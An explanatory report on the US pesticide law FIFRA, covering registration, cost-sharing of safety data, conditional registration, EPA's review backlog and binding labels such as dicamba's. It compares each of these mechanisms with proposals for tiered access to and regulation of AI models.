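# US pesticide law as a precedent for tiered access to AI models: registration, binding labels and restricted-use products

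## What FIFRA regulates, and why AI policy might learn from it

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) is the main US pesticide law. Congress passed it in 1947 and rewrote it in 1972, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers it. A company needs EPA's approval, called registration, before it may sell a pesticide. Federal law then requires buyers to follow the approved label. Only specially certified people, or those working under them, may apply the most hazardous products.

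People who write rules for artificial intelligence must choose whether to put duties on the company that builds a model, on the people who use it, or on both. US pesticide law has put duties on both manufacturers and users for more than fifty years.

### What counts as a pesticide

*Title 7* of the U.S. Code, which covers agriculture, defines a pesticide by its purpose, as any substance or mixture intended to prevent, destroy, repel or mitigate a pest. The term also covers substances intended to alter plant growth, strip leaves or dry out plants, as well as nitrogen stabilisers, which slow the loss of nitrogen from soil. Pests include insects, rodents, weeds and fungi, as well as bacteria and viruses that are not on or in living people or animals. A disinfectant for hospital floors can therefore be a pesticide, while an antibiotic given to patients is not.

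The lawyer Keith Matthews stresses in his lecture slides, *Toxic Chemical Regulation* (2026), that the definition of a pesticide depends on intended effect and not on a substance's inherent characteristics. EPA therefore has to establish what a seller intends, and its *Pesticide Registration Manual* gives three ways to do so. The first is to show that the seller states or implies, on the label or anywhere else, that the substance works as a pesticide. The second is to show that the product contains an active ingredient and has no significant commercial use except as a pesticide or as raw material for one. The third is to show that the seller knows, or that the law treats the seller as knowing, that buyers will use the substance for a pesticidal purpose.

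The first route covers many products. According to EPA's *What is a Pesticide?*, a picture of a pest on the label is a sign that the product is a pesticide, so a company can bring a liquid under the statute by adding such a picture, without changing the liquid itself. Toxicity does not determine whether a product is a pesticide, although EPA examines it closely when reviewing an application. Products that work by physical or mechanical means, such as traps, are classed separately as "devices", which need no registration but are still subject to other parts of the statute. EPA also fully exempts some substances, including natural cedar and certain minimum-risk products.

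### The people and agencies involved

Within EPA, the Office of Pesticide Programs reviews applications and the Office of Enforcement and Compliance Assurance oversees compliance. The registrant is the company that holds the registration and must meet the duties attached to it. Under EPA's manual, registrants are entirely responsible for their product and its labelling. A second company may sell the same product under its own name as a "supplemental distributor", but the registrant must ensure that the distributor's label also complies.

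FIFRA also regulates dealers. Its phrase "to distribute or sell" covers selling a product, offering it for sale, holding it for shipment and shipping it. The law can apply to online marketplaces too; Matthews cites orders that EPA issued to eBay and to Amazon.com Services. A pest-control firm that sprays a customer's house and leaves no unused product behind is not a seller.

The main distinction among people who apply pesticides is whether they are certified. Certified applicators may use, or supervise the use of, restricted-use pesticides, which are products, or particular uses of them, that EPA has closed to the general public. Private applicators treat land that they or their employers own or rent, to produce farm commodities. Commercial applicators handle nearly all other uses. An uncertified worker may also apply a restricted product under a certified applicator's direct supervision.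 Unless the label demands more, the supervisor has only to give instructions, keep control and be available if needed, and may be somewhere else during the spraying.

States do much of the daily work of regulating pesticides. Most run EPA-approved programmes that train and certify applicators, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's legal overview, *Pesticides*. States may also restrict a product's sale and use more tightly than EPA does, or allow an extra use of a registered product to meet a "special local need". They cannot permit what federal law prohibits, and they cannot require labelling that differs from the federal label. This overriding of state law by federal law is called preemption.

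### From fraud to safety to use

Congress arrived at this arrangement in three steps, and the early ones had little to do with safety. *Pesticide Problems, Part I* (Hockenberry, Coppess and Endres, 2026) describes how farmers before 1910 relied on two poisons, Paris green and lead arsenate, that varied widely in quality. Some brands were too weak to work and others were strong enough to injure the crop. Six states had already passed purity laws, beginning with Louisiana in 1890. Growers, entomologists and manufacturers all wanted a federal law. Manufacturers wanted one because bad products hurt the whole trade and complying with a different law in each state cost money.

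The resulting Insecticide Act of 1910 banned adulterated and fraudulently labelled products. It did not require registration or set a safety standard. At the House hearing, a congressman asked whether insecticides would kill birds. The entomologists' representative replied that such cases were rare enough to ignore, and the discussion returned to product quality.

The second step came in 1947, after new synthetic chemicals had reached the market. The original FIFRA replaced the 1910 Act and covered all "economic poisons", as Congress then called pesticides. It required sellers to register each product with the Department of Agriculture. If a product injured people or other vertebrates when used as directed and its label carried no warning, it counted as misbranded and was unlawful to sell. Congress wanted registration because officials had often learned of a dangerous product only after it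 had done damage.

But under the 1947 Act, the Secretary of Agriculture could not refuse to register a product, according to *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a Supreme Court case about cancer warnings on the weedkiller Roundup. The law was still concerned mainly with whether products worked and did not regulate their use, according to *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA)*, an archived EPA summary, so a farmer could ignore the label without violating the statute.

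Public concern about pesticides grew through the 1950s and 1960s, first over residues in food and then over harm to wildlife. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* appeared in 1962, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee the next year. In 1970 the new EPA took over pesticide registration from the Department of Agriculture. President Nixon signed the Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act on 21 October 1972.

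This Act kept FIFRA's name and replaced nearly all of its text. Before registering a product, EPA now had to find that the product would not cause unreasonable adverse effects, a test that weighs risks against economic and social benefits. The Act also gave EPA stronger enforcement powers and made it unlawful for anyone to use a registered pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling", which is known as off-label use. EPA (1972) announced that it would write the regulations over the following four years, and its head, William Ruckelshaus, called the law the most important in its field since 1947.

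Congress has amended the statute several times since. A 1978 change let dealers sell a restricted product to an uncertified buyer if a certified applicator will apply it. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 tightened the standard for residues in food and set up periodic review of old registrations. A 2003 law introduced fees in exchange for deadlines on EPA's decisions. Still, a second farmdoc daily article in the same series (2026) describes the 1972 policy as largely unchanged after 54 years.

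Hockenberry and colleagues argue that Congress designed pesticide law chiefly to protect manufacturers, and that a binding label lets a manufacturer answer any injury by blaming the farmer for misusing the product. The record of 1910 supports the first claim well, since manufacturers lobbied for the statute and said why. The 1972 Act supports it less well, because it put a regulator that could refuse and cancel registrations between manufacturers and the market. The second claim does not depend on anyone's motives, and it applies to any scheme that binds users, because the maker can blame harm on a user's failure to follow the rules.

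### Who owes what

Most of the present duties appear in a single list of unlawful acts, which dates from the 1972 Act and is in Title 7 of the U.S. Code. Six of the prohibitions concern distribution and sale. Nineteen more range from defacing a label to falsifying test data, and many of these apply to "any person". The table lists the main duties by party and the limits on what states may do.

| Party | Main duties |
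|---|---|
| Maker (registrant) | Register the product before sale, with supporting data and a proposed label. Sell it only with the approved label and the declared composition. Report new information on adverse effects. Register production sites, keep records and pay annual fees. |
| Seller (dealer, distributor, retailer) | Sell only registered products that are neither adulterated nor misbranded. Make no claims that differ substantially from those in the registration. Supply restricted-use products only to certified applicators, or to buyers for whom a certified applicator will apply them. State the restriction in advertising. |
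| Ordinary user | Follow the label. Leave the label intact. Do not alter the product in a way that defeats the statute's purpose. Do not apply restricted-use products except under a certified applicator's direct supervision. |
| Certified user | Meet every duty of the ordinary user. Hold a valid certificate. Instruct and control anyone who applies restricted-use products under supervision, and be available to them. |
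| State | Permit no sale or use that federal law prohibits. Impose no labelling that differs from the federal label. Within those limits, a state may certify applicators and add its own restrictions on sale and use. |

Under FIFRA, pesticide makers have the most duties, and these continue after the sale. Users have only a few, but they apply to a homeowner with a can of wasp spray as well as to a farmer with a thousand acres.

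### The question for AI

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) sort proposed AI rules by whether they regulate the model, its uses or the company behind it.

Model-level regulation binds the developer of an AI model, usually once the model meets a technical criterion. One example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers of those models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

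Use-level regulation binds those who use a model. The paper's example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required businesses to write risk-management plans and impact assessments when an AI system made decisions that could affect a person's access to necessities such as work, credit and health care. The bill also covered developers and distributors, so proposals do not always keep to one level.

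Entity-level regulation attaches duties to a company because of what it is or how much it spends, regardless of which model is involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a trigger of $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. Such rules could cover how a firm guards its trade secrets, vets its staff and uses unreleased models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this level mainly because they think models change too fast for a technical threshold to track and users cannot detect dangers built in during training, but they still see some role for the other two levels.

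How a developer releases a model matters as much as which level the law chooses. Structured access means offering the model through a controlled interface, such as a website or a paid API, so the provider can set conditions, monitor use and cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can copy the file, run it privately and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

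Writers on AI regulation often compare it with drug approval but mostly mention FIFRA only in passing, so the comparisons with pesticides here are this report's own unless credited to a named writer. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast AI with drugs, which they argue regulators can approve one by one because development is slow and because nothing the firm does later will usually make a shipped pill more dangerous. A failure in a bank's processes, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and they expect the most advanced AI systems, once in wide use, to pose systemic risks like those of large financial institutions. Pesticides are closer to drugs than to banking, so their objection to drug approval as a model for AI also applies to FIFRA's registration stage.

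Drug law and FIFRA treat users differently. A doctor may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a purpose its label does not mention, but a farmer who sprays a registered insecticide on a crop its label does not cover has, in most cases, broken federal law. FIFRA therefore combines rules for products, uses and companies, which the AI debate tends to separate. EPA approves a particular product for particular uses, the label passes the conditions of that approval on to the buyer, and the registrant has some duties as a company, such as registering each production site.

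A herbicide maker cannot watch how its product is used after selling it, and a developer that has published its model's weights is in roughly the same position. Congress dealt with pesticide makers' loss of control by placing duties on users. A provider that offers structured access keeps more control than any pesticide maker has, and it can reserve some capabilities for customers it has vetted, much as dealers must reserve restricted-use products for certified applicators. Neither comparison is exact. A model file can be copied without limit, unlike a drum of herbicide. EPA's test of intent also depends on the seller having some purpose in mind for the product, and the developer of a general-purpose model offers it for almost any purpose.

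## How a pesticide wins approval before sale

EPA has the most influence over a pesticide before the first sale. The maker submits studies and a proposed label, and EPA assesses the risks and weighs them against the benefits. Any approval covers only the uses on the agreed label.

### The application and its studies

Under Title 7 of the U.S. Code, an applicant must give EPA the product's complete formula, a copy of the proposed labelling, every claim it intends to make and the directions for use. It must also ask EPA to classify the product for general use, restricted use or both. It can support its claims by describing its own tests or by citing published data or data EPA already holds.

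EPA staff have 21 days to check that the application is complete. They then have 45 or 90 days for a technical screen, which checks whether the data are accurate and consistent with the proposed label. An applicant that fails the screen has ten business days to correct the problem before EPA must reject the application. If the product contains a new active ingredient (the component that acts on the pest) or would change the pattern of use, EPA also publishes a notice and allows 30 days for comment.

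The studies take far more work than the forms. CropLife America's *Pesticide Risk Assessment Process*, a leaflet from the pesticide makers' trade association, puts the number of studies at about 150 per registration. EPA's *Data Requirements for Pesticide Registration* explains what each kind is for. Chemistry studies establish what is in the product, including impurities. Toxicity tests on animals range from a single short exposure to feeding studies that last most of the animal's life and can reveal cancers that shorter tests miss. Other studies measure how much of the pesticide reaches the person spraying it, how far the spray drifts, how long the chemical stays in soil and water, and how much remains on food.

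Some studies are required only if earlier ones raise concerns. For wildlife, a company starts with short laboratory tests on birds, fish and invertebrates. Reproduction and life-cycle studies may follow, and EPA asks for field studies only when the simpler tests cannot predict the effects or the potential for harm is high. EPA may waive a study or accept a substitute. Under its rules in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, it may also require more than the standard list if the routine data are not enough.

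EPA also uses the results to write the label. For example, it uses the short-term toxicity tests to decide what protective clothing an applicator must wear and how long farm workers must stay out of a treated field.

The applicant pays for the studies and either runs them or hires a laboratory. The studies must follow federal standards of good laboratory practice, according to a rule reprinted by the National Academies Press. EPA reviews the results but does not normally repeat the experiments.

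### How rivals share the cost of data

After one company has paid for the studies on a chemical, a rival could copy the product without paying for any tests, but making the rival repeat every study would waste money and laboratory animals. Congress therefore gave the original company a period of exclusive use of its studies, followed by a right to payment from rivals that rely on them.

For an active ingredient first registered after 30 September 1978, exclusive use lasts ten years from that registration. During that time, EPA may not consider the data in support of a rival's application without the original company's written permission. The company gets one extra year for every three "minor uses" it registers, up to three extra years. Minor uses include small-acreage crops that might not otherwise repay the cost of testing.

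After that, a rival may rely on the data without permission but must offer to pay for any item the original company submitted within the past 15 years. If a company submitted its studies in 2013 and won registration in 2015, rivals would need its permission until 2025, would have to offer payment until 2028, and could then rely on the studies without paying.

The companies, not EPA, negotiate the price. If they have not agreed on a price or a way of reaching one within 90 days of the offer, either may ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency that helps settle disputes, to appoint an arbitrator. The arbitrator's award is final unless a court finds fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. EPA does not wait for the result to decide on the rival's application, so the original company cannot keep the rival off the market by prolonging the dispute. The original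 company forfeits its payment if it refuses to take part, and if the rival refuses, EPA must deny its application or cancel its registration.

A company that buys a registered pesticide and mixes it into its own product does not have to submit data on the purchased ingredient or pay separately for that data. The seller can recover the cost of the data through the price of the ingredient.

### Weighing risk against benefit

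EPA scientists use the studies to estimate how much harm a given dose causes and how much of the pesticide people, animals and plants are likely to encounter. A highly poisonous bait in a sealed box may therefore pose less risk than a milder chemical sprayed over a whole field. EPA has scientific experts peer-review these human and environmental assessments.

The approval test is whether the product would cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". To decide whether a risk to people or nature is unreasonable, EPA must consider what using the pesticide would cost and what it would gain, for the economy and society as well as the environment, but the statute assigns no weights to these factors. EPA can therefore approve a product it expects to do some harm. The same harm may be acceptable when the pesticide is used on a crop with no other protection but unacceptable when it is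 used on a lawn.

Food residues must meet a stricter standard. Before setting a maximum residue level, EPA must find a "reasonable certainty" that the residue will do no harm, counting all exposure through diet and other non-occupational sources. For products used in public health programmes, such as mosquito control, EPA must weigh the pesticide's risks against the risks of the diseases the pests carry. If a new active ingredient is likely to jeopardise a protected species, EPA requires protective measures before deciding whether to register it.

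EPA must register a product if it finds that the product's composition justifies the claims made for it, that its labelling complies with the law, that it will do its intended job without unreasonable adverse effects, and that it will not generally cause such effects "when used in accordance with widespread and commonly recognized practice". EPA may waive proof that the product works. Read naturally, the last requirement means that EPA should consider what users commonly do, so a company could not rely on instructions that most people would ignore.

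The statute also bars EPA from refusing to register a product because it is inessential, or from preferring one qualifying product to another. So a company with the tenth effective weedkiller for maize has the same right to a registration as the company with the first.

To add another crop to a pesticide's label, a company must usually apply again with data on that crop, and EPA assesses the extra exposure. Within 30 days of registering a pesticide, EPA must release the supporting data to the public, except for trade secrets and other protected information.

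### Fees, deadlines and the backlog

The Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA), a 2003 law that Congress last renewed in December 2022, sets deadlines for EPA in exchange for industry fees. Companies pay a one-time fee for most applications and an annual fee for each product on the market. The annual fees mainly fund the re-examination of older chemicals. EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report*, which covers the year to 30 September 2025, shows how well EPA met its deadlines.

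EPA completed 1,731 fee-paying applications that year and was late on about 65% of them. That share would have been higher without the 408 applications in one miscellaneous category, which had a 30-day limit and took 19 days on average. Outside the miscellaneous categories, EPA missed the deadline on about 80% of applications. The table gives average times for some of the larger or more important categories.

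| Type of application | Completed | Average days | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New active ingredient, conventional, for food crops, reduced risk (R020) | 8 | 1,509 | 548 |
| New active ingredient, antimicrobial (A431) | 5 | 1,291 | 365 |
| New active ingredient, biological (B590) | 34 | 838 | 573 |
| New use of a conventional pesticide (R170) | 29 | 875 | 475 |
| New conventional product (R300) | 92 | 290 | 122 |
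| Amendment to a conventional product (R351) | 89 | 358 | 243 |

The "reduced risk" category is for chemicals that should be safer than those already in use, and Congress told EPA to speed up reviews of these chemicals. The eight reviews that EPA completed in 2025 took just over four years on average.

At the end of the year, 2,310 fee-paying applications were still pending, 1,696 of them for conventional pesticides. EPA counts 1,247 applications as its backlog, down from 1,271 a year earlier. It made more progress on minor changes that carry no application fee, cutting that backlog from nearly 13,000 to around 9,000.

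Shortages of money and staff cause some of the delay. Application and annual fees usually cover about a third of the pesticide programme's costs, and Congress pays the rest. The law bars EPA from charging application fees in any year when Congress provides less than $166 million. In 2025 Congress provided about $138 million but passed a provision that let EPA keep charging them. The Office of Pesticide Programs had the equivalent of 809 full-time staff in 2005 and 553 in 2025. EPA has since lent it about 58 people from other offices and moved 54 research scientists into a new division that supports its reviews.

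The late rate may not be directly comparable with those of earlier years. Before the 2022 renewal, EPA and an applicant could agree to move a deadline for any reason. Congress then limited the reasons, and only 3% of the applications completed in 2025 had a renegotiated date.

EPA formally denied no fee-paying applications in 2025. It sent "do not grant" letters for 18, which end the review deadline but leave the application open, often with a chance to send more information. The reasons EPA listed were mostly missing or faulty data, and only one of the 18 involved a concern about exposure. Companies withdrew another 106 applications. Some may have expected a refusal, but the figures do not distinguish them from companies that had changed their plans. EPA therefore turns products away mainly by asking for more data, and counting denials would understate how much the review screens out.

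### Experimental permits and state approvals

An experimental use permit lets a company ship and apply an unregistered pesticide, or test a registered one for a new use, to gather the field data it needs for approval. Under EPA's rules, companies generally need a permit for field trials on more than ten acres of land. EPA can set conditions on the trial, limit how long it lasts, and revoke the permit if the conditions prove inadequate. Food crops from the trial may be sold only if EPA has set a residue limit for the pesticide or exempted it from one.

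EPA's *Registering Pesticides* describes emergency exemptions, which let a state use a pesticide in a way EPA has not registered. A state agency usually requests one when an outbreak threatens a crop and no registered product will control it, and EPA sets a time limit. States can also register an extra use for a special local need, but EPA reviews the decision and may disapprove it.

Some pesticides, such as certain plant-oil repellents, are exempt from registration as minimum-risk products. To qualify, a product must contain only ingredients that EPA lists as acceptable, name every ingredient on the label and make no claim to control disease-carrying pests. The seller decides whether its product meets these conditions, and EPA does not review it first.

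### Approval before all the data arrive

Conditional registration has been the most disputed of these exceptions. Congress added it in 1978 to fix a problem created by its 1972 standard. EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration* illustrates the problem with two identical products, A and B. EPA approved A under old data rules. By the time another company applied to sell B, EPA required more studies. B lacked them, so the law required EPA to refuse it, even though A remained on sale.

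Under the 1978 change, EPA may approve such a near-copy while studies are still outstanding if doing so would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable adverse effects. It may add a new use to an existing product on similar terms if the company has already supplied satisfactory data on that use.

The test is stricter for a new active ingredient. The company must not have had enough time to complete the missing study since EPA began requiring it. EPA must also find that use in the meantime will cause no unreasonable adverse effects and is in the public interest. EPA officials told auditors that companies usually get one to four years to supply the missing data, and EPA can cancel the registration if they do not.

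In 2010 an environmental group complained that EPA was overusing this power and not tracking the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated and reported in *EPA Should Take Steps to Improve Its Oversight of Conditional Registrations* (2013) that EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations, or 69%, as conditional. EPA had already concluded that the database overstated the number. The software did not let staff change a product's status after a company had met its conditions, and staff had also used the conditional code for other things, such as approvals that depended on a change to the label's wording.

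More seriously, GAO found that EPA had no reliable way to tell whether companies had sent the missing studies on time, or whether its own staff had reviewed them. A pesticide could therefore stay on the market for years without the data that EPA had made a condition of approval. GAO had first pointed to EPA's confusing records in 1986, according to the news report *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013).

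The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, saw the audit as support for its own criticisms. In *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess*, it argued that EPA had improperly let the insecticide clothianidin and the germ-killer nanosilver onto the market, and that GAO had found poor follow-up on foramsulfuron and acetamiprid.

EPA replied that its handling of conditional registrations had created no extra risk. Its officials told GAO that late studies had sometimes led to minor changes in a registration, but they could not recall one that had led to a cancellation. This is weak evidence of safety, because EPA did not know at the time which studies were missing. EPA's stronger argument is that a product substantially the same as one already on sale adds little new risk. An EPA deputy director told GAO that these near-copies, together with new uses, made up the bulk of conditional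 registrations. In GAO's survey, some respondents praised the process for bringing new products to market sooner, while others worried about products that EPA had not fully evaluated.

EPA accepted GAO's recommendations. *Conditional Registration* (2014) reports that EPA trained its staff, standardised its codes and rewrote its website. EPA also published a table of the studies it had required for each new active ingredient conditionally registered since 2000. In April 2014 it announced that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data and that it had completed its reviews. A later edition of the table, *Status of Conditional Registrations under FIFRA sec.3(c)(7)(C) from 2000 through 2022* (2022), shows, for example, that a fish toxicity test for the antimicrobial bethoxazin arrived in September 2006, ten days before the deadline. Bethoxazin's registration ended in 2011.

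GAO closed its last recommendation in June 2024, almost eleven years after the audit, when EPA showed that it had an automated tracking system. By then EPA had stopped granting conditional registrations for new active ingredients. It still grants them for new products and new uses, but the published table leaves these out. This makes the conditional registrations that EPA still grants harder for outsiders to check than the kind it has stopped granting.

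### Can EPA trust the makers' data?

The company that wants to sell a pesticide also produces most of the evidence about its safety. Critics see this as an obvious conflict of interest, because the company chooses the laboratory and knows that an unfavourable result could keep the product off the market.

The industry group CropLife America responds that applicants, not taxpayers, should pay for the studies, which typically cost millions of dollars for a new active ingredient. That is a good reason for companies to pay, but not for letting them choose who does the work. Applicants could instead pay into a fund that EPA would use to commission the studies.

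EPA relies on controlling how the tests are done. It publishes test guidelines, requires good laboratory practice and reviews the data itself, and it can ask for another study if one looks unsound. In three of its 18 "do not grant" letters in 2025, EPA cited doubts about the "validity and accuracy" of submitted data, so its reviewers do sometimes reject a company's evidence. Laboratory inspections are another check, but federal auditors found that EPA rarely used the results in initial registration decisions, though it sometimes used them in later re-examinations.

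Companies that have submitted everything EPA asked for complain about delays. EPA attributes the delays to a high volume of applications, and says it cannot be sure of meeting its deadlines when Congress provides less than the $166 million on which the 2022 Act relies. Long reviews keep unproven chemicals off the market for longer, but they also leave older and possibly more harmful ones in use while their replacements wait. A long average wait does not prove that reviews are thorough, since an application may spend much of that time in a queue. In 2025 EPA reported that it had not completed the technical screen for 744 conventional applications.

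### Registries, approvals and permits for AI

In AI policy, "registration" often means less than it does under FIFRA. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that developers be required to register their largest models with the government, chiefly so that officials would know what exists. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks once the model meets the Act's criterion for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this criterion. The developer does not have to wait for approval. These schemes resemble FIFRA as enacted in 1947, when officials could not yet refuse a registration.

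*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) combines registration with safety standards and discusses licences for the most capable models, which would give a regulator something like EPA's power to refuse registration. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considers an approval system modelled on drug regulation and finds that it fits AI poorly in several ways. One is that the product is hard to define, since a general-purpose model has nothing like a pesticide's fixed formula.

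EPA's deadlines are another reason for caution. An AI developer that waited 1,509 days for a decision would probably have replaced the model several times. Even 548 days, the time EPA is supposed to take for a reduced-risk food-crop chemical, is long for an AI release. A regulator could shorten the wait by letting developers release a model while some tests were still outstanding, as EPA did with conditional registration. Before granting the first such approval, it would need a working record of which tests each developer owed, which EPA did not have until decades after 1978.

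Experimental use permits suggest a way to regulate models that companies use internally before release. Stix and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of such use was largely absent, and looked to other safety-critical industries for ideas. A permit on the FIFRA pattern would let a developer run an unreleased model for a stated purpose and period, with a limit on its scale and a duty to report problems. Small experiments would need no permit, just as pesticide field trials under ten acres need none. The comparison breaks down because a field trial exists mainly to gather data for registration, while an AI company may gain most of a model's value by using it for its own research and might never apply to release it.

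Data compensation would only partly carry over to AI. EPA can accept one company's studies in support of another's product because both contain the same chemical. AI models trained by separate companies are different products, so a safety test of one provides little evidence about the other. The rule would work better for companies that build on the same base model. They could rely on the original developer's test results and pay a share of the cost, and the arbitration procedure would stop the developer from using its data to shut them out. FIFRA's exemption for companies that buy a registered ingredient is a close parallel.

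Governments have also tested some AI models themselves before release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements were voluntary and did not give the institute power to block a model. EPA, by contrast, can keep a pesticide off the market but depends on the maker's laboratories for most of its evidence.

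## How the label binds the user

EPA approves a pesticide on the assumption that people will use it as the label directs, and federal law makes almost any other use an offence. For example, in February 2026 EPA approved three products containing the weedkiller dicamba for spraying over growing cotton and soybeans, and published its reasons for the restrictions on their labels.

### From a risk finding to a label sentence

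Seed companies have engineered some cotton and soybean varieties to survive dicamba, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill the weeds without killing the crop. The main danger is to plants outside the field. Grapes, tomatoes, pears and oak trees are highly sensitive to dicamba, according to the KCUR public radio report *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (2026). Very small amounts can injure ordinary soybeans.

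EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* describes three ways dicamba escapes from a field. Wind can carry off fine droplets during spraying (drift). Dicamba that has already landed can turn to vapour and move through the air for several days (volatility). Rain or irrigation water can wash it onto surrounding land (runoff). EPA chose label restrictions to deal with each route.

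| Route | Main restrictions on the 2026 labels |
|---|---|
| Drift | Coarse droplets and a drift-reducing additive. Spray released no more than two feet above the crop or ground. Wind between 3 and 10 mph. A 240-foot buffer on the downwind side. |
| Volatility | An additive that slows evaporation. No ammonium sulfate in the tank. No spraying if the temperature will reach 95°F, and limits on acreage between 85°F and 95°F. |
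| Runoff | No spraying on saturated soil. At least three "points" from EPA's menu of conservation practices, such as cover crops, and six points in some areas with endangered species. |

EPA also halved the yearly limit to one pound of dicamba an acre, which reduces the amount that can escape by any route.

EPA raised the required amount of the additive that reduces evaporation from 20 to 40 ounces an acre, and then had to decide which brands would qualify. EPA's *Notice of Pesticide* (2026), the approval for Bayer's dicamba product Stryax, sets out a laboratory test for new brands. The tester sprays soil with dicamba and the new additive, seals it in a plastic chamber and draws air through a filter for 24 hours to measure how much dicamba has evaporated. The test runs at 75, 85 and 95°F, and the upper two temperatures match the limits on the label. To qualify, an additive must leave no more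 dicamba in the air than 40 ounces of the existing brand does. Bayer lists the qualifying brands on a website that the user must check before spraying, so a farmer who uses an unlisted additive breaks federal law.

EPA concluded that dicamba poses no unreasonable risk "when applied according to label directions", so the conclusion holds only if applicators comply. The test of common practice that EPA applies at registration partly guards against noncompliance. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's guide, *The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act Frequently Asked Questions*, EPA can apply the same test later and move to cancel a product whose common use causes unreasonable harm.

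### What a label contains

The U.S. Code's *Environmental Pesticide Control* subchapter defines a pesticide's "label" as the text on or attached to its container. The "labeling" also includes any material that accompanies the product or that the label refers to. The label of Bayer's Stryax refers to the company's website, so the website is part of the labeling, and a false statement there would make Stryax unlawful to sell.

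Congress excluded current official publications of EPA and some other government bodies from this rule, so a reference on a label does not turn them into labelling. But the Stryax label instructs users to obtain EPA's online endangered species bulletins for their area and obey them, so anyone who ignores that instruction violates the label itself.

The front page of the Stryax label has the product's name, its active ingredient and concentration, its registration number, the states that allow it, and a box restricting it to certified applicators. It also has the warning "Keep out of reach of children" and the signal word "Caution", which is milder than "Warning" or "Danger". For products highly toxic to people, the statute requires a skull and crossbones, the word "poison" in red and a treatment for poisoning on the label.

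First aid comes next, followed by precautions on hazards to people, protective clothing and risks to water. The directions for use, which take up most of the document, specify the crops, doses, timing, equipment and weather, and keep workers out of a treated field for 24 hours. The last pages cover storage, disposal and Bayer's limits on its liability.

The statute also requires makers to display mandatory wording prominently and in terms "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual" under normal conditions of purchase and use. A product that fails this test is misbranded, and selling it is illegal.

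Only the mandatory sentences on a label are binding. They use wording such as "must" and "do not", while advisory sentences use "should" or "consider". The Stryax label lists its mandatory and advisory drift instructions under separate headings. An applicator must measure the wind on site before starting and at every refill. The label only advises measuring it at least every hour, so an applicator who checks at the required times has met the binding requirement even if the refills are two hours apart.

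The division is less clear in other places. The advisory part opens with a sentence in capitals that makes the certified applicator responsible for avoiding drift off the site. Elsewhere the label forbids letting any spray drift onto desirable plants. This rule prescribes a result rather than a method, so an applicator could use the right nozzles in the right wind and still violate the label if droplets reached a neighbour's tomatoes. The wording on rain is also unclear. Users are to "avoid" spraying when they expect rain before the product dries, which is weaker than "do not" but stronger than "consider".

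### The offence and its exceptions

Section 12(a)(2)(G) of FIFRA bans any person from off-label use, which the statute defines as a use that the labelling does not permit. A label that covers apples and pears therefore rules out plums, even if it does not mention them. The ban applies to users who have not signed anything or bought the product, so a neighbour who borrows a can has the same duty as its owner. Failing to read the label does not exempt a user.

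The definition allows six kinds of departure from the label. Without these exceptions, a gardener who used half the stated dose would break the law. The examples below are hypothetical, except those that mention Stryax.

| Permitted departure | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A lower dose, weaker mixture or fewer treatments | The label gives two pints an acre and the grower applies one. | The label may forbid any change from the stated amount. |
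| A pest that the label does not list, on a crop, animal or site that it does | The label covers aphids on apples. The grower sprays apple trees against leafhoppers. | EPA may require the label to restrict use to the listed pests if it finds that other uses would cause unreasonable harm. |
| A method of application that the label does not prohibit | The label describes a tractor-mounted sprayer and the grower uses a backpack sprayer. | The label may allow only the methods it names. Stryax users may not spray from the air or through irrigation equipment. |
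| Mixing the pesticide with fertiliser | A farmer adds a weedkiller to liquid nitrogen and makes one pass over the field. | The label may prohibit the mixture. Stryax users may not add ammonium sulfate, a common fertiliser. |
| Use under an experimental permit, an emergency exemption or a state's special-local-need registration | A state gets EPA's permission for rice growers to fight an outbreak with a product registered only for wheat. | Users must keep to the terms of that permission. |
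| Any other use that EPA finds consistent with the statute's purposes | EPA accepts an equivalent glove when the type on the label is out of stock. | EPA has to make the decision. A user's own judgement is not enough. |

The first two exceptions fit how EPA assesses risk. A lower dose usually means less exposure. Spraying apples against a different insect adds little that EPA has not already examined, because the crop, the dose and the residue on the fruit stay the same. Spraying an unlisted crop could leave residues that EPA has never assessed, and Congress made no general exception for it.

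A weak dose of pesticide, however, can leave the hardiest weeds alive to breed, and over several seasons the weeds in that field may become resistant. EPA's terms for Stryax require Bayer to advise farmers to apply full rates to the weeds hardest to control. The statute would still let a farmer use less unless the label specifically prohibited it.

### What Congress heard about unread labels

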